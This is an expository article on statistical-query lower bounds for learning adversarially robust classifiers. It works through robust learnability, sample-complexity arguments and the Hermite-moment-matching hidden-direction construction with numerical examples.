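# Statistical-query lower bounds for learning robust classifiers on hidden-direction distributions

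## Robust classification and learning from statistical queries

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, get it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration is often too small for a person to see, yet it can completely change the output of a strong neural network. Why this happens is still in dispute. One proposed explanation is that a classifier that resists small alterations exists, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but finding it takes too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) first made this idea precise in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They built an artificial task from Gaussian (bell-curve) data in many dimensions and proved that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot solve it robustly. These algorithms learn from statistical queries, which means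 they have access only to approximate averages over the data.

### Robust classifiers and robust learning

Inputs are points in d-dimensional space, drawn from a distribution D₀ for class 0 and D₁ for class 1. For a fixed distance ε, called the robust radius, the ε-robust loss of a classifier f at a point x of class i is 1 if f(x + z) differs from i for some displacement z of length at most ε, and 0 otherwise. Since z can be zero, every ordinary mistake is also a robust mistake.

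A classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust for the pair (D₀, D₁) if its average ε-robust loss is at most δ on each class separately, so low loss on one class cannot offset high loss on the other. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary classification. The classifier makes a robust mistake at x if it misclassifies x, or if it classifies x correctly but its decision boundary passes within ε of x. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the share of points within ε of the boundary. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) use this in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* to bound the robust error by bounding those two quantities.

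For example, suppose the points of class 1 are spread evenly over a rectangle in the plane, with horizontal coordinate between 1 and 3 and vertical coordinate between −3 and 3, and the points of class 0 are spread evenly over its mirror image on the left, from −3 to −1. The vertical line through the origin separates the classes and every point is at least 1 away from it, so the classifier that uses this line is (ε, 0)-robust for every ε below 1. If the line moves right to 0.9, every point still gets its correct label, but a perturbation of length 0.5 to the left carries any class 1 point with horizontal coordinate under 1.4 across the line. Those points make up a fifth of the class, so the second classifier is only (0.5, 0.2)-robust, even though both classifiers have zero ordinary error.

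If the learner already knows the pair, it has nothing to learn. A classification task is therefore a family of pairs, where the learner knows the family but not which pair produced its data. Rotating the two rectangles in the picture together about the origin gives such a family, with one pair for each angle. The learner doesn't know the angle and receives n sample points from each class.

Two properties of a family are easy to confuse:

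- It is robustly feasible if every pair in it has some (ε, δ)-robust classifier. The rotated rectangles are feasible at radius 0.9 with δ = 0, because the separating line can rotate along with them.
- It is robustly learnable with n samples if one procedure, whichever pair supplied the data, returns an (ε, δ)-robust classifier with probability at least 2/3. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, since O(n log(1/η)) samples bring the chance of failure down to any chosen η.

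Feasibility requires that a robust classifier exist, and learnability requires that there be enough data to find one. Neither definition limits running time, so a procedure that tries all 2^d candidates would qualify. This is clearer in the conference version, *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which defines learnability using a classification mapping instead of the preprint's classification algorithm.

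Whether a perturbation of size ε is large depends on the length of the inputs. In a standard Gaussian distribution on d dimensions, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so the squared length of a point is a sum of d terms that each average 1. The length is therefore close to √d for most points. At d = 10,000, nearly every sample has length between 97 and 103, so a perturbation of length 1 is about one per cent of the sample's length.

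Along any one fixed direction, however, the typical deviation of a Gaussian point is only 1, so an adversary who puts the whole perturbation into a single well-chosen direction can undo the ordinary variation there. If a flat boundary cuts the Gaussian cloud in half through its centre, about 68 per cent of the points lie within distance 1 of the boundary. A robust radius of a few units is therefore demanding, even though it is small compared with √d.

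### Four explanations and a fifth

The 2018 preprint lists four possible reasons why all known classification methods are vulnerable, and treats them as mutually exclusive:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but the computation is intractable.
4. An efficient method exists and nobody has found it yet.

The explanations exclude one another only for a given task. The third can hold for an artificial task while the fourth holds for photographs, so an artificial example shows that an explanation is possible but not that it is the right one for images.

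For the first explanation, the preprint cites Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, who modelled images as the output of a generator fed with Gaussian noise. However a Gaussian is divided into two substantial parts, most points lie within a constant distance of the boundary. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, a perturbation of order L is therefore enough to change the class of most images. Bubeck and colleagues answer that people classify images robustly with a low error rate, so L is probably too large for the bound to be informative about real images. They also discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which networks had to distinguish points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, but a classifier that measures the length of the input is robust, so the vulnerability comes from the networks rather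 than the task.

The best-known case for the second explanation comes from Schmidt and colleagues. They took two Gaussian clouds with centres about √d apart. A single sample suffices for ordinary classification, but robustness to a constant-size change in every coordinate takes at least on the order of √d samples. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, have since shown that in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, whatever set of alterations the adversary may use. This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because ordinary learning on their clouds needs far fewer samples than it does in the worst case.

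The literature on defences can be read as a search for the algorithm that the fourth explanation says is missing. In 2018 the best defence, by Madry and colleagues, got under 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 0.01. Ordinary classifiers scored above 95 per cent on the unaltered images. The 2019 version added that a year of work had changed little. Despite later progress, Hanneke and Shaeiri still describe heuristic defences that later attacks broke and provable ones that scale poorly, and Lange and colleagues consider robustness for large modern systems far from reach. Eight years of failure is some evidence against the fourth explanation, but it doesn't show whether the problem is impossible or only hard.

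The list omitted a possibility, which Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in a follow-up note, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A robust classifier might exist, and the learner might even know it, yet evaluating it on an input could take too much computation. Their example uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Class 0 consists of random n-bit strings, and class 1 consists of generator outputs grown from n/2 random bits. At most 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings are outputs, so the rule "is this string close to an output?" separates the classes even after large perturbations. By the definition of the generator, though, every efficiently computable classifier does hardly better than random guessing.

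Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, turned the amended list into five possible "worlds". Without relying on cryptographic assumptions, they also gave examples of the new world, in which an efficient ordinary classifier exists but an efficient robust one does not.

For exactly Gaussian data, Lange and colleagues have now largely closed this gap. Suppose a function has boundary ratio K, meaning that for every radius ε at most a fraction Kε of the points lie within ε of its boundary. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within δ of that of the best such function, with a fraction of order Kε of the points lying within ε of the classifier's boundary. It runs in time about d^(K²/δ²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as long as Kε is no larger than order δ. This nearly matches a known lower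 bound for statistical-query algorithms that need not be robust. Robustness therefore adds little to the running time on Gaussian data, although the exponent is around 100 when K = 1 and δ = 0.1.

This result does not apply to the 2018 task because its data are not exactly Gaussian. They could not be, since two classes that split a true Gaussian distribution equally cannot both stay far from the boundary, given the 68 per cent figure above.

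### Learning from statistical queries

For a problem like this one, where the data are random samples, theorists have no general way to prove that every efficient algorithm fails. They can derive hardness from an unproven conjecture, or they can restrict the algorithm and prove hardness outright. The statistical-query (SQ) model takes the second approach by limiting the algorithm to averages over large samples. Kearns introduced it in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (journal version 1998) to deal with wrong labels in training data. A single mislabelled example can mislead an algorithm that reacts to individual examples, but an algorithm that uses only averages can correct for the noise. If each label flips with probability η, and P is the true probability of an event that reverses whenever the label does, then the event has probability (1 − 2η)P + η in the noisy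 data, and P can be calculated if η is known. With η = 0.1, for example, a true value of 0.7 appears as 0.66, and (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7.

In Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner can only query an oracle, an idealised source of answers, instead of seeing examples. It submits a function h with values between 0 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and the oracle returns some number within τ of the true average of h. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) extended the definition from labelled examples to arbitrary distributions. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues use, each query returns two numbers, one within τ of the average of h over D₀ and one within τ of its average over D₁. The learner may base each query on earlier answers and must output a classifier at the end.

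Suppose the unknown angle in the rotated rectangles example is 60 degrees, and the learner queries h(x) = (x₁ + 5)/10, where x₁ is the first coordinate. No point is farther than 4.3 from the origin, so h stays between 0 and 1. The centre of the class 1 rectangle is at distance 2 in the direction of 60 degrees, at (1, 1.73), so the true average of h over class 1 is 0.6. With τ = 0.01, the oracle may answer anything from 0.59 to 0.61. A second query, (x₂ + 5)/10, has a true average of 0.673 over class 1.

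Undoing the scaling gives each coordinate of the centre to within 0.1, which determines the direction to within about 4 degrees. The line through the origin perpendicular to the estimated direction is at least 0.78 away from every point of both classes, so the two queries produce a (0.75, 0)-robust classifier.

In practice, a learner has samples rather than an oracle, but it can estimate the answer to a query h by averaging h over many data points. For k queries, Reyzin's *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives a bound of O(log(k/η)/τ²) fresh samples per query, where η is the allowed probability that any answer misses its tolerance. For the two queries above, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 30,000 points to keep that probability under 1%. The rough rule in the 2018 preprint, which drops constants and logarithms, is T/τ² samples for T queries, or 20,000 here. Kearns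 showed that all the queries can often share one sample, whose size grows only logarithmically with the number of queries the algorithm could ask.

The restriction to statistical queries is milder than it looks. Feldman and colleagues list many standard methods, including gradient descent, that fit the model or have close counterparts in it. The one provable exception they knew of was Gaussian elimination over a finite field.

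Another worry is that the oracle can shift its answer by up to τ in whichever direction hurts the learner most, which random sampling error would not do. Reyzin's survey covers an "honest" variant of the oracle that draws real samples and returns the query's average value on them. Similar lower bounds hold for this variant, so the hardness does not come from adversarial answers alone.

### Why a tiny tolerance makes the bound stronger

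A smaller τ gives the learner more accurate answers and so makes it more capable. *Dealing with Range Anxiety in Mean Estimation via Statistical Queries* (2016) states that n samples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/√n, so a million examples give τ ≈ 0.001 and ten billion give τ ≈ 0.00001. A lower bound that held only for τ = 0.01 would not rule out a learner that succeeds by collecting more data.

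The 2018 theorem holds for τ as small as exp(−C·d^c), for some positive constants C and c. It does not specify convenient values, but if C = 1 and c = 1/2, for illustration, the tolerance at d = 10,000 is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). Answering one such query from samples would take around e^200 samples, more than 10^86, which exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem shows that even if the learner receives answers this accurate without drawing any samples, it still needs exponentially many of them.

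The lower bound applies to learners that access the data only through estimated averages, but a learner with unlimited computing time can solve the same task from a number of samples proportional to d.

### The theorem in plain words

In the form given in the 2019 version, the result is that for every robust radius ε, however small, there is a classification task in d dimensions with these properties:

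- An efficient algorithm learns an ordinary, non-robust classifier from a number of samples polynomial in d.
- A polynomial number of samples also determines a classifier with robust radius (log d)^0.49, while almost all inputs have length of order √d.
- No efficient statistical-query algorithm finds a classifier that is robust even at radius ε. With exponentially small τ, it still needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

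The theorem is strong because of the gap between the second and third properties, which means the learner cannot secure even a radius much smaller than the best available one. The available radius grows very slowly. At d = 10,000, (log d)^0.49 is about 3, before constants, while the inputs have length 100. The 2018 preprint states the informal theorem with any fixed radius M in place of this expression. In its formal version, the bound weakens as the radius approaches √(log d), and then holds only against somewhat less precise oracles. The same result holds, with slightly longer inputs, when the perturbation limit applies to each coordinate separately.

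The theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but each property needs its own argument. A few samples must be enough to find a robust classifier for the right pair, even though the family contains exponentially many pairs. The two classes must be far apart in space, yet almost every query must have nearly the same average on both. The data must also contain a feature that makes ordinary classification trivial but doesn't help with robust classification.

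## Why few samples suffice when a robust classifier exists

The proof that a modest number of samples determines a robust classifier is short. A classifier with high robust error soon makes a robust mistake on some sample, so the samples can quickly eliminate bad candidates even when there are very many.

Suppose a finite list F contains a robust classifier for every pair in the family. The learner knows the family, so it can write F down before it sees any data. Bubeck and colleagues then apply robust empirical risk minimisation, which scores each candidate in F on the samples and returns the one with the lowest score. To score a candidate, the learner finds the share of class 0 samples on which the candidate makes an ε-robust mistake, does the same for class 1, and takes the larger share. The returned candidate need not be the classifier F lists for the true pair, since any candidate that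 is robust on the true pair will do.

### The proof for a finite list

The easiest case is δ = 0, where the listed classifiers make no robust mistakes on their own pairs, so the right classifier always scores zero. A candidate is bad if its robust error exceeds δ' on at least one class. The probability that a bad candidate makes no robust mistakes on n samples of that class is at most (1 − δ')^n, which is below e^(−δ'n). By the union bound, some bad candidate scores zero with probability at most |F|·e^(−δ'n). Once n reaches (ln |F| + ln 3)/δ', this bound is at most 1/3, so the learner succeeds with probability at least 2/3, as required.

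When δ is above zero, the right classifier makes mistakes too, and a bad one might beat it by luck. The general theorem is that an (ε, δ)-robustly feasible family is (ε, δ + δ')-robustly learnable from a number of samples per class of order

(δ + δ')/δ'² · log |F|,

where δ' is the extra error the learner accepts.

Let p be a candidate's true robust error on its worse class and p̂ its score on the samples. Each class's share of mistakes is an average of n independent zeros and ones, so p̂ is usually within about √(p/n) of p. By the Chernoff bound, the probability of a deviation s times as large falls roughly like e^(−s²/2). A union bound over all |F| candidates requires s² of order log |F|, so with probability at least 2/3, every candidate's score is within a constant times √(p·log |F|/n) of its true error.

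Now take n = 4(δ + δ')/δ'² · log |F| and ignore that constant. The right classifier has p ≤ δ, so its score is at most δ + δ'/2, and the winner's score can be no higher. For a candidate with p = δ + δ', the deviation is at most δ'/2, so its score is at least δ + δ'/2. The deviation grows only with the square root of p, so every candidate with a larger p scores strictly more than δ + δ'/2 and cannot win. The winner's true robust error is therefore at most δ + δ'. (Both published versions print δ + δ' as the bound on the right classifier's score. The argument needs δ + δ'/2, which the choice of n supplies.)

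### Few samples, exponential time

For δ = 0, δ' = 0.01 and a list of 2^1000 candidates, the natural logarithm of the list size is about 693 and the factor in front is 4 × 0.01/0.0001 = 400. About 277,000 samples per class are therefore enough, ignoring the constant in the Chernoff step. The direct elimination argument for δ = 0 lowers this to about 69,000. If the right classifier errs on 5 per cent of points and the learner accepts an error of up to 6 per cent, the first figure rises sixfold, to about 1.7 million.

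Searching the list can take infeasibly long. Doubling the list adds 277 samples to the first figure but doubles the number of candidates to score. With 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301, a machine that scored 10^18 per second would need around 10^283 seconds. Scoring a single candidate may also be slow, because the learner must check, for every sample, whether any displacement of length up to ε changes the answer.

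This procedure takes exponential time, but the task may not require it. For the rotated rectangles, two statistical queries were enough to find the angle without searching through a list. Showing that the hidden-direction task has no such shortcut takes a separate proof. The theorem here bounds only the number of samples. The logarithm of the number of hidden subspaces is at most of order d, so order d samples suffice at 1 per cent error.

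### Families with infinitely many pairs

The rectangles can have any orientation, so their family is infinite and a bound that depends on log |F| is vacuous. The usual remedy is to replace |F| with the covering number, which is the size of the smallest finite set of pairs such that every pair in the family is close to one in the set.

"Close" has to mean that a robust classifier for one pair still works for its neighbour. Bubeck and colleagues allow two kinds of change:

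- A small amount of probability may move any distance. Total variation distance measures this: it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Making a robust mistake is an event, so a total variation distance of δ' raises the robust error by at most δ'.
- All of the probability may move a small distance. The measure here is the infinity-Wasserstein distance, the smallest r such that one distribution turns into the other when no point moves farther than r. A classifier with robust radius ε on one distribution keeps a radius of at least ε − r on the other, at no cost in error.

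For the rectangles, the second kind of change is enough. Every point lies within 4.25 of the origin. If the learner lists 160 evenly spaced angles, turning any pair to the nearest listed angle therefore moves each point by less than 0.09. One separating line per listed angle gives 160 candidates, and for every pair at least one candidate has zero robust error at radius 0.81. By the elimination argument, about 620 samples per class then suffice for a robust error of 1 per cent.

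Total variation alone would be too strict for the data models that matter here. A neural generator turns a few random numbers into an image with thousands of pixel values, so its outputs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all images. If its weights change slightly, the new sheet can miss the old one almost everywhere, which makes the total variation distance close to 1 although the outputs have barely moved. The infinity-Wasserstein distance alone would also be too strict, because it depends on the point that moves farthest. The generator's random inputs are Gaussian and occasionally very large, and on those inputs a small change in the weights can move the output a long way. The proof therefore has to discard that small share of the probability.

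With both changes allowed, the bound for generators comes from rounding. Take a generator with m weights between −B and B, ℓ layers, at most d units per layer, and activation functions that do not stretch distances much, such as the common ReLU. If two sets of weights differ by a total of Δ, the outputs on an input x differ by at most Δ·‖x‖·(dB)^ℓ. The learner can therefore round every weight to a fine grid and move nearly all outputs by less than δ'. The grid spacing has to shrink exponentially with the number of layers, but the logarithm of the number of grid points is only of order mℓ·log(dB/δ'). If each class distribution lies within transport distance r of some such generator, the learner gives up robust radius of order r + δ' and needs a number of samples of order

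(δ + δ')/δ'² · mℓ·log(dB/δ').

This bound is polynomial in everything that describes the generator, but it is still large. For a generator with a million weights in ten layers, B = 1, d = 3,072 (the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image), δ = 0 and δ' = 0.01, it gives more than ten billion images per class, ignoring constant factors. The bound is only an upper limit and may be very loose. It rules out an exponential need for data, but it does not show that existing image collections are large enough.

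### The two-Gaussian example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the √d lower bound for two Gaussian clouds in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). A single labelled sample, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, gives a usable direction w, and the classifier takes the sign of the inner product of w with a new point. The shared θ contributes d to this product, while the two noise vectors contribute about σ²√d, which is a small multiple of d if σ is small enough, so the ordinary error is at most 1 per cent.

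An adversary who can change every coordinate by up to ε can shift the inner product of w and the input by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. With one sample, those coordinates are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the shift is about ε·d^(5/4), which is larger than the signal d unless ε is below about d^(−1/4). Averaging n samples divides the noise by √n, so the shift falls below the signal once n is of order ε²√d.

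Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better, whatever its computing power. They drew θ at random. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z, and to the learner a new point from the first class is Gaussian around z and one from the second is Gaussian around −z. If every coordinate of z is smaller than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from points in the first class and add it to points in the second. The two classes then look identical, and no classifier does better than chance. The coordinates of z have typical size √n/d^(1/4), and the largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(log d). The adversary therefore succeeds whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. Accounts of this example often omit the log d factor.

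Bubeck and colleagues answer that this hard case amounts to about 2^d possible distributions, so robust empirical risk minimisation solves it with order d samples. That bound is correct, but simple averaging needs only order √d samples and almost no computation, so this example is feasible in both data and computation. The number of extra samples that robustness requires also depends on the shape of the noise. Schmidt and colleagues built a second model from points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, where one sample again suffices for ordinary learning. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one sample is also enough for a robust classifier.

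Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They used adversarial training, which runs gradient descent on the loss at the worst perturbation it can find within the robust radius of each example. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47 per cent of new images under attack. Without an attack, it correctly classified about 87 per cent of new images. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far less data than robust accuracy did.

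The search evidently succeeded on the training images, which suggests that the problem was too little data. But the finite-list theorem suggests another explanation. A large network can represent far more classifiers than a short list designed for the task would contain, and many of those that fit the training images will fail on new ones. Searching only a suitable short list would reduce the data needed, but nobody has such a list for photographs, and searching it might be intractable. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

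### The cost of robust PAC learning

Learning theorists usually fix the set of classifiers and let the data distribution be anything, as in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, whereas Bubeck and colleagues fix the family of distributions and allow any classifier. The standard measure of the size of a set of classifiers is its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. In this PAC setting, the adversary can have an arbitrary set of permitted alterations for each input, not necessarily a ball, and the learner knows these sets.

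Robust empirical risk minimisation can fail in this setting. For some set of classifiers with VC dimension 1, no learner that returns a member of the set succeeds, even if some member has zero robust error. The size of such a set must be exponential in the number of samples, since otherwise a union bound would guarantee success. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this failure cannot occur if the regions near the classifiers' boundaries also form a collection of low VC dimension.

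*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and independent work by Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the need for a condition by letting the learner return a majority vote. The learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on many random subsamples and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers on each input. A single such classifier may make a mistake somewhere near almost every point, and one mistake near a point counts as a robust error there. Classifiers from different subsamples tend to err in different places, so most of them are right at any one altered input. If some classifier in the set has zero robust error, order v/δ' samples give a robust error of δ'. If none does, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that order v/δ'² samples give a robust error within δ' of the lowest in the set. The previous upper bound could be exponential in v.

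The learner may still need a lot of computation. Montasser counts how many times the learner must run the minimisation and proves that, for some sets of classifiers, any learner needs 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, however much data it has. At v = 20, that is about two million runs. For many natural sets, including half-spaces, which have flat boundaries, the required number is only of order v.

For the two Gaussians, the PAC bound on the number of samples is of order d, like the finite-list bound, because linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension d.

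### The premise about natural data

The finite-list theorem counts against the "too much data" explanation for real images only if natural data belong to a family with a small cover. Bubeck and colleagues call this a standard assumption, and neural generators that produce convincing images make it plausible. A critic can still deny it, because the lemma requires much more than convincing samples. Nearly every real image must lie within distance r of a matching generated one, and r must be smaller than the robust radius, or no robustness remains. For attacks as small as those on CIFAR-10, a generator would have to reproduce the photographs almost exactly. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues ask for a hardness result on natural data and concede that researchers have no agreed description of the distribution of natural images.

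## The hidden-direction distribution

Bubeck and colleagues alter a Gaussian distribution along a few hidden directions to create two classes that are far apart but give similar answers to almost every statistical query. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already used a single hidden direction in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2017) to prove that several estimation problems are hard for statistical-query algorithms.

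### One unknown direction

The 2017 construction starts from a distribution A on the real line, which the learner knows, and a unit vector v in d-dimensional space, which it does not. To draw a sample, take a point from the standard Gaussian, remove the part of it that lies along v, and put ξ·v in its place, where ξ is a fresh draw from A. The sample then follows A along v and is standard Gaussian in all d − 1 perpendicular directions. Its density is

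P_v(x) = A(v·x) · exp(−‖x − (v·x)v‖²/2) / (2π)^((d−1)/2),

where v·x, the inner product, is the position of x along v. If A is itself the standard Gaussian, the direction leaves no trace.

Anyone who knows v can project the data onto it and see A in a histogram. If w is another unit vector and t is its inner product with v, a sample's position along w is tξ + √(1 − t²)·g, where g is an independent standard Gaussian. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has an inner product of about 0.01 with v, so the learner sees ξ scaled down to about one per cent of its size, and the rest is Gaussian noise.

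Statisticians call the search for such a direction non-Gaussian component analysis. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) credits Blanchard and colleagues with introducing it in 2006, and it came out of signal processing. The definition has not changed since 2017, and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) uses the same density. A changes from one paper to the next. For mixtures of Gaussians, Diakonikolas and colleagues took A to be a row of narrow bumps. To show that estimating a Gaussian's mean from corrupted data is hard, they took a slightly shifted Gaussian and added a small polynomial correction that cancels the shift's effect on the low moments. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) uses an A supported entirely on the positive side of a boundary.

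The relevant case here is the row of bumps. In d dimensions, the bumps become parallel layers, each thin along v and with the usual Gaussian spread in every other direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues call them "parallel pancakes". With d = 10,000 and two bumps near −1 and +1, the pancakes are 2 units apart, but a typical point in one is about 100 units from its centre. A mixture of L such layers can be learned from order L·log d samples if computing time is unlimited, but Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms need time of order at least d raised to a constant multiple of L.

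Their problem involves one unknown distribution, but classification needs two. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use two stacks of pancakes along the same hidden direction, one for each class, with the layers of one stack between those of the other.

### Two classes with the same low moments

The j-th moment of a distribution is its average of x^j. If A agrees with the standard Gaussian on the first m moments, then every polynomial of degree at most m in the d coordinates has the same average over the hidden-direction distribution as over the standard d-dimensional Gaussian. With m = 2, for example, the mean is zero and every direction has variance 1, so principal component analysis, which identifies directions of unusual variance, can't identify the hidden direction. The one-dimensional distributions for the two classes, A for class 0 and B for class 1, must both match the Gaussian's first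 m moments for a large m and occupy separate parts of the line.

The smallest useful case has two points against three. Let A put probability 1/2 on each of −1 and +1. Let B put 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and +√3, which is about ±1.73. All odd moments are zero by symmetry, and the even ones are:

| Moment | Standard Gaussian | A: {−1, +1} | B: {0, ±√3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
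| 4th | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6th | 15 | 1 | 9 |

A matches the first three moments of the Gaussian and B matches the first five, so the two classes have the same first three moments. Every point of A is at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73, from every point of B.

These points are the roots of x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, the second and third Hermite polynomials. The nth Hermite polynomial, He_n, has degree n, and the Gaussian average of its product with any polynomial of lower degree is zero. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method for computing Gaussian averages, places weights on the n roots of He_n so that the weighted average of any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 equals its Gaussian average.

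With suitable weights, the n points match the Gaussian average of every polynomial p of degree at most 2n − 1. Dividing p by He_n gives p = q·He_n + r, where q and r have degree at most n − 1. The Gaussian average of q·He_n is zero by the property above, and its weighted average is zero because He_n vanishes at every point. The two averages of p therefore agree if they agree for r, and n weights are enough to make them agree for every polynomial of degree at most n − 1.

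The weights also have to be positive, since they serve as probabilities. Let p be a polynomial of degree n − 1 that vanishes at every root except one. Its square has degree 2n − 2, so the quadrature gives the square's average exactly. That average is positive and equals the weight of the remaining root times the square's positive value there, so the weight is positive. The weight at a root x is n!/(n²·He_{n−1}(x)²). For n = 3, this gives 6/9 = 2/3 at zero, where He₂ is −1, and 6/36 = 1/6 at ±√3, where He₂ is 2.

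Bubeck and colleagues use the m roots of He_m for class 0 and the m + 1 roots of He_{m+1} for class 1. Both classes then match at least 2m − 1 moments, more than the m their proof requires. The roots of consecutive Hermite polynomials alternate, so class 1 has one point between each pair of neighboring class 0 points and one beyond each end.

Matching more moments brings the classes closer together. Three points against four match five moments, with a smallest gap of 0.60. The 2018 preprint illustrates the construction with ten points against eleven, which match 19 moments and have a smallest gap of 0.33. These figures are all close to 1/√m, and the paper proves that the gap is always at least of that order. The proof starts from the fact that the derivative of He_{m+1} is a multiple of He_m. The roots of He_m are therefore where He_{m+1} has a peak or a trough, so the gap is the distance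 between a root of He_{m+1} and the nearest peak or trough.

That distance cannot be very small, because a Hermite polynomial cannot bend too sharply. In the physicists' scaling, the n-th polynomial times e^(−t²/2) satisfies Z″ + (2n + 1 − t²)Z = 0. A sine wave that satisfies Z″ + (2n + 1)Z = 0 rises from zero to its peak over a distance of π/(2√(2n + 1)). Since 2n + 1 − t² is at most 2n + 1, the Hermite function rises from a root to its next peak over at least that distance. A similar comparison bounds the distance from a peak to the next root.

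### Blurring the points

Isolated points cannot be the final distribution. They have no density, and the measure of correlation in the lower-bound proof is infinite for them. Each class therefore receives a little Gaussian noise. In place of a point x drawn from A, use

√(1 − σ²)·x + σ·y,

where y is an independent standard Gaussian number and σ² is the blur variance. The class now has a smooth density that is positive everywhere, with its mass in narrow bumps around the original points, pulled slightly towards zero. Class 1 gets the same treatment. The size of σ also matters for lattice algorithms, which can exploit layers that are too thin.

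The blur preserves the matched moments. Expanding the j-th power of the sum leaves only products of moments of x and moments of y, none of order higher than j. The moments of x match those of a Gaussian up to order 2m − 1, so up to that order the sum has the same moments as if x were Gaussian. These are the moments of a standard Gaussian, because adding two independent Gaussians in these proportions gives a standard Gaussian. Differences above that order shrink slightly. With σ = 0.1, the fourth moment of class 0 in the small example rises from 1 to 1.04, while that of class 1 stays at 3.

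The drawback is that a point can now fall far from its class's centres. At σ = 0.1, the centres of class 0 are at ±0.995 and those of class 1 at 0 and ±1.723, so the smallest gap between centres is still about 0.73. Let S₀ be the set of numbers within 0.25 of a class 0 centre and S₁ the set within 0.25 of a class 1 centre. These two sets are about 0.23 apart. A draw from either class leaves its own set only if the noise exceeds 0.25 in magnitude, or 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 1.2 per cent of the time.

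The paper sets σ = 1/m, which makes sense only for large m. At m = 2, σ would be 0.5 and the noise would mix the classes together. As m grows, σ shrinks faster than the gap between the classes' centres, so half the gap is about √m/2 standard deviations. At m = 100, the centres are about 0.1 apart and σ is 0.01, so the probability that noise carries a point past the midpoint is less than one in a million. This probability still falls exponentially in m when the sets have positive width.

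### Many hidden directions and a majority rule

With one hidden direction, the classifier that picks a label by whether v·x is nearer to S₀ or S₁ is robust only up to a radius of half the distance between the sets. This radius is 0.11 in the small example and of order 1/√m for large m, so it shrinks towards zero as the moment matching improves. The other d − 1 directions don't help distinguish the classes, because both classes have the same Gaussian distribution there.

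Bubeck and colleagues therefore hide the same one-dimensional pair in k directions. They choose k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k, which span the hidden subspace. The k positions u₁·x, …, u_k·x are independent draws from the blurred A in class 0 and from the blurred B in class 1. In both classes, x is standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to the subspace. Knowing the subspace is not quite enough to recover the layers, because they are perpendicular to the particular vectors u₁, …, u_k and not to other directions in the subspace.

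If two points differ by at least s in each of k perpendicular directions, they are at least s√k apart. But in the small example with k = 25, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one coordinate falls outside its set, so requiring every coordinate to be in its set would leave out too many points. The paper instead defines T₀ as the set of points with at least 90 per cent of their k hidden coordinates in S₀, and defines T₁ the same way for S₁. A point in T₀ and a point in T₁ can each have up to a tenth of their coordinates outside the required set, so in at least 80 per cent of the coordinates the first point is in S₀ and the second is in S₁.

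At k = 25, 90 per cent of the coordinates is at least 23, so a point in T₀ and a point in T₁ are properly separated in at least 21. They differ by at least 0.23 in each of these, so T₀ and T₁ are at least √21 × 0.23, or about 1.05, apart. A point falls outside its class's set only if three or more of its 25 coordinates stray, which happens with probability about 0.4 per cent.

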